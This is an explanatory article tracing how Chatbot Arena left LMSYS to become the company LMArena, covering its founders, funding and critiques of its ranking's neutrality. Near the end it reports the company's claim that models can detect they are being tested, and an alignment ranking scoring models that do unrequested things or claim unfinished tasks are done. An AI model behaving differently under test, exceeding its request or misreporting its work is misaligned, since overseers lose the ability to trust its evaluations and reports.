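Quinn's investor profile credits the site's creation to Chiang and Angelopoulos. Maureen Zhang, in *LMArena*, a company profile for the research arm of the venture firm Contrary, writes that "the pair launched Chatbot Arena" in 2023 as a side project under LMSYS. She is wrong about the launch, because Angelopoulos is not among the six people who announced it and, by his own account, he arrived later. Zhang also leaves out Zheng and Sheng, whom the launch post lists first. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the Arena's rankings by outside researchers, states only that the site started "under LMSYS" and names no creators.

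The investors' version is more accurate from 2024 on, when Chiang was running the site and Angelopoulos had joined him. In 2025, LMArena's former blog listed the two as "leads", with Zheng and Sheng among 15 "contributors" and Hao Zhang as an adviser. That is a plausible description of the project at the time, but it is misleading when writers use it to identify the 2023 founders.

Quinn also singles out Chiang, writing that with Stoica's advice he "enlisted his fellow students" to compare a language model's verdicts with people's preferences, and that this became the first version of the Arena. Chiang may have proposed the idea or brought people together, neither of which a byline would record. But Zheng is listed first on both the launch post and the paper that made this comparison. Chiang also gave Latent Space a different account, in which "we" extended a demonstration site step by step,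 and he did not credit himself or anyone else with the idea of the anonymous vote.

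## How Chatbot Arena left LMSYS Org

After the March 2024 paper, most of the students behind Chatbot Arena went back to other research, and Zheng and Sheng concentrated on SGLang. But Chiang gave up his earlier work on cloud computing to run the site. When he spoke to Latent Space that September, he introduced himself as a fifth-year doctoral student "working on Chatbot Arena these days". Angelopoulos, who was a year further into his doctorate, said he was working on it "150%".

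By then more than a million people had voted on the site. During 2024, AI companies had begun entering unreleased models anonymously to see how the public would rate them before launch. Angelopoulos called this a pivotal moment, and Chiang agreed that it was "huge". Chiang said that the companies had trouble evaluating their own models, and that the Arena wanted to help all the leading laboratories test theirs. Companies might well pay for this service, but the Arena still depended on donations.

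It was also short of people. Angelopoulos asked the podcast's listeners for help with the site's servers, with tests of models that handle more than text, and with a feature that would let visitors run code a model had written. He said the team was "just like an academic research lab" and not equipped for a project of this kind.

### The "graduation" of September 2024

On 20 September 2024, LMSYS said in *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* that the Arena now had its own website and blog at lmarena.ai. LMSYS wrote that it was time for the project "to graduate and stand on its own", citing more independence for the Arena and its long-term growth. It said the site would expand into coding, complex tasks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model break its rules), and that LMSYS would continue as an incubator for new projects. The post is signed only "The LMSys Team", so it is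 unclear who made the decision.

Angelopoulos gave Latent Space a more specific reason the next day. He said people who heard "LMSYS" thought of Chatbot Arena, which was "not fair" to the other projects. Chiang added that they wanted to support new projects, which was why they called the change a graduation. The confusion between the names appeared in the podcast itself, where the introduction called the site "Chatbot Arena, fka LMSYS" and one of the hosts spoke of a model's "LMSys Elo".

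Fairness to the other projects explains why the Arena needed a new name and address, but not why it needed more independence. Angelopoulos's complaint about the lack of staff probably comes closer to explaining that. With a million voters, the site needed engineers and a steady income. SGLang didn't need the voters or the publicity that came with ranking other companies' products.

LMSYS incorporated as a non-profit in the same month, though its About page doesn't give the day. Its announcement didn't mention the new corporation, and neither did Chiang or Angelopoulos in the interview. The hosts seem not to have known about it, since they wrote that LMSYS would stay "an academia-driven group at Berkeley". LMSYS had no legal form before it incorporated, so unless it did so before the Arena left, there was no legal body for the Arena to leave. The visible changes were the site's name, its address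 and the people who spoke for it.

LMSYS promised that the Arena would remain "a close partner", but it didn't mention any agreement over the code, the votes or the name. The code was the least likely to cause trouble because it was open source. The votes became more valuable because the Arena company later built a business on analysing its users' feedback. The site dropped "Chatbot" and "LMSYS" from its name and kept "Arena", while LMSYS went on listing Chatbot Arena among its projects. Neither side objected to that arrangement in public statements. In a community update from early 2025, LMArena still wrote of a "continued strong partnership with LMSys".

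### From academic project to company

For almost seven months after the announcement, the Arena was publicly neither an LMSYS project nor a company. In its early-2025 update, LMArena described itself as a team of contributors and advisers that was looking for ways to grow.

In *LMArena's $100M Vision*, a second Latent Space interview, recorded at a research conference in late 2025, Angelopoulos said that Anjney Midha of a16z had incubated the project. Midha formed a legal entity for it and gave it grants before the founders had committed to starting a company. Web Directions' summary of the episode also names Sequoia among the early backers.

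It is unclear whether Midha formed that entity before or after the site left LMSYS. If it already existed, "independence" in the September 2024 announcement meant something more concrete than a new web address, and LMSYS left that out of the post. a16z was already involved by March 2024, when the Arena team thanked it as a sponsor in their paper.

On 17 April 2025 the team announced, "We are starting a company to support LMArena!" It described the project's origins as the work of "a handful of PhD students and undergrads" at Berkeley. The company was called Arena Intelligence Inc., according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025), and the founders said it would give them the resources to make significant improvements. Maginative reported in *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* that the founders had not yet settled their exact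 titles. Their plans included fixing old usability bugs and building features that users had asked for.

In its company profile *Arena*, the investor Lightspeed lists Angelopoulos as chief executive, Chiang as chief technology officer and Ion Stoica as chairman.

Angelopoulos said the founders chose to form a company because the project couldn't have grown enough as an academic group or a non-profit. In September 2024, though, he had told Latent Space that the team wasn't "trying to make a buck". He may have been sincere, because by his later account the founders took money from Midha before they decided to form a company. His argument is easy to believe about an academic laboratory, which can't easily hire dozens of engineers, but harder to assess for a non-profit. LMSYS chose to be a non-profit at the time of the separation, but it didn't have to pay for a free service with millions of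 users.

The company had no difficulty finding money.

| Round | Announced | Raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | May 2025 | $100 million | roughly $570 million | no paid service yet |
| Series A | January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| Series B | October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | over $100 million |

The amounts of the first two rounds come from LMArena's announcement. The seed valuation is an estimate based on a Reuters report that the company's value had tripled to $1.7 billion in about eight months. The October figures come from HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) and match those in *短短10个月几乎翻倍* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

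"Annualised" revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it isn't what the company earned in a year. Latent Space put January revenue at $2.5 million a month, or $30 million annualised. Between January and October, annualised revenue more than tripled while the valuation less than doubled, so the price investors paid fell from about 57 times annualised revenue to at most 31 times.

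The site is still free to use, and the company makes its money from AI Evaluations, a service it launched in September 2025. The company uses feedback from the site's users to produce detailed analyses of how models perform, which it sells to AI developers and other businesses. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the service had brought annualised revenue to $100 million by June 2026.

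Others gradually stopped mentioning LMSYS when they described the Arena's origins. By October 2026, both HedgeCo.Net and IT之家 introduced the Arena simply as a Berkeley research project from 2023. The company itself, LMArena, mentioned only Berkeley when it described its origins in April 2025, but wrote in its seed funding post that it had started "under UC Berkeley / LMSys".

### Can the company judge its own customers?

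One objection to the business model is that a company that takes money from model makers has a reason to keep them happy, and so may not rank them impartially. The founders tried to answer this objection from the start. In April 2025 they promised that their ranking would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider", as Maginative reported, and LMArena repeated the pledge when it announced its seed funding.

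Doubts about the Arena's dealings with AI companies began before the Arena became a company, however. In September 2024 the Latent Space hosts asked about a suspicion that had spread when OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini came second in the ranking. The suspicion was that a company could enter five versions of a model anonymously, wait for the votes, and release whichever scored best. The winning version would likely be one whose score happened to come out too high, so its published score would be partly luck. Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse.

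Angelopoulos accepted that the effect existed but gave two reasons not to worry. The team's simulations showed that with five versions it was small compared with the ordinary variation between voters. Voting also continued after a model's release, so new votes would gradually outweigh any luck in the earlier ones. If necessary, the team could widen the margins of error with a standard correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of versions. With five versions, a 95 per cent margin would become a 99 per cent one.

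If all the versions are equally good and each measured score has a standard error, or typical error, of five points, the best of five will score about six points too high on average, and the best of 27 about ten points too high. If a model then collects 3,000 votes before release and 27,000 afterwards, the early votes make up a tenth of the total, and a ten-point error shrinks to roughly one point. Angelopoulos was therefore right that the error is corrected over time, but a company gets most of its publicity in the first few days, before much of that correction has happened.

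New votes also can't correct for a model designed to please the voters. That problem came up in April 2025, shortly before the founders announced the company. Meta had entered a version of its new Llama 4 model that it had customised to appeal to human voters, not the version the public could download. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" what it had entered. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, added the downloadable version to the site and tightened its rules.

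*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper led by researchers at the model maker Cohere, made the broader case later that month. It found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result, and it counted 27 such versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which could help them train models to do well there.

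This is good evidence that the site gave large companies an advantage, even though Cohere competes with those companies and had an interest in the result. It isn't evidence that payment distorts the ranking, because the study came out five months before the paid service existed. The advantages it described developed while the Arena was still an academic project funded by donations. A non-profit Arena could have had the same problem, since it would also have needed large companies to supply their newest models.

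Angelopoulos responded to the criticism in his late-2025 interview. According to Summify's machine-written summary, he said that the company lists models by performance, not by what their makers pay, and that nobody can pay to have a model removed. This addresses the concern that companies can buy places in the ranking, but not the possibility that paying customers learn more than others about what voters like and use it to improve their scores. That possibility depends more on what information the company sells and to whom.

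When the company announced its October 2026 funding, it claimed a larger role for itself, arguing that fixed tests stop working once a model detects that it is being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use. At the same time, it published a ranking of alignment, meaning how well models do what people intend. IT之家 reported that the ranking covers three kinds of failure: doing things the user didn't ask for, attributing facts or statements to the wrong source, and claiming to have finished a task when it isn't done. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first results, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth.

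The neutrality objection is stronger for the alignment ranking than for the original one. In the original, visitors choose which answer they prefer, and the company mainly decides which models to show and how to count the votes. To rank alignment, the company must also decide what counts as misbehaviour. Outsiders would struggle to check those decisions for favouritism without knowing which model makers were customers and how much they paid.

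### What became of LMSYS and its founders

LMSYS Corp. remained much smaller and is funded by donations. In *Donations*, LMSYS says it spends the money on computing and open-source development, and that it needs many sources of donations to remain a public charity. US tax law generally treats a charity with only a few donors as a private foundation, which has to follow stricter rules. LMSYS names 19 donors, most of which sell chips or computing time, including Nvidia, AMD and Google Cloud. These companies benefit when free software such as SGLang runs well on their equipment. Another donor, a16z, also invested in the company that grew out of LMSYS.

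SGLang has replaced the Arena as the organisation's best-known project. In 2026 LMSYS launched an SGLang Consortium with Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google, Meta and several younger companies. LMSYS also supports doctoral students through its 2025 fellowships.

Zheng and Sheng went to work for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. RadixArk, a company that grew out of SGLang, has since raised $100 million in seed funding, the same amount as the Arena company. Pulse 2.0 reported in *RadixArk Launches With $100 Million In Seed Funding* that RadixArk maintains SGLang and is building a paid platform on top of it for training and running models. RadixArk also develops Miles, a framework for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. YesPress, a profile site and a weaker source, presents Sheng as the person behind RadixArk's mission and reports that the investor Accel led the round at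 a $400 million valuation.

RadixArk and the Arena company both grew out of LMSYS projects, but SGLang hasn't left LMSYS as the Arena did. LMSYS still presents SGLang as its flagship, runs the consortium in which RadixArk is one of several members, and publishes technical posts about RadixArk's software. This may be because many companies can use and improve SGLang at once, whereas the Arena is a single website with a single ranking that somebody has to run.

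The founders' current ties to LMSYS Corp. are less clear. The About page lists no officers or directors, so it doesn't show whether Chiang, Stoica, Gonzalez or Hao Zhang has a formal role there. Chiang and Stoica hold senior posts at the Arena company, but either could also sit on a charity's board. US charities generally have to name their directors in public annual tax returns, which would be the best evidence on the question.
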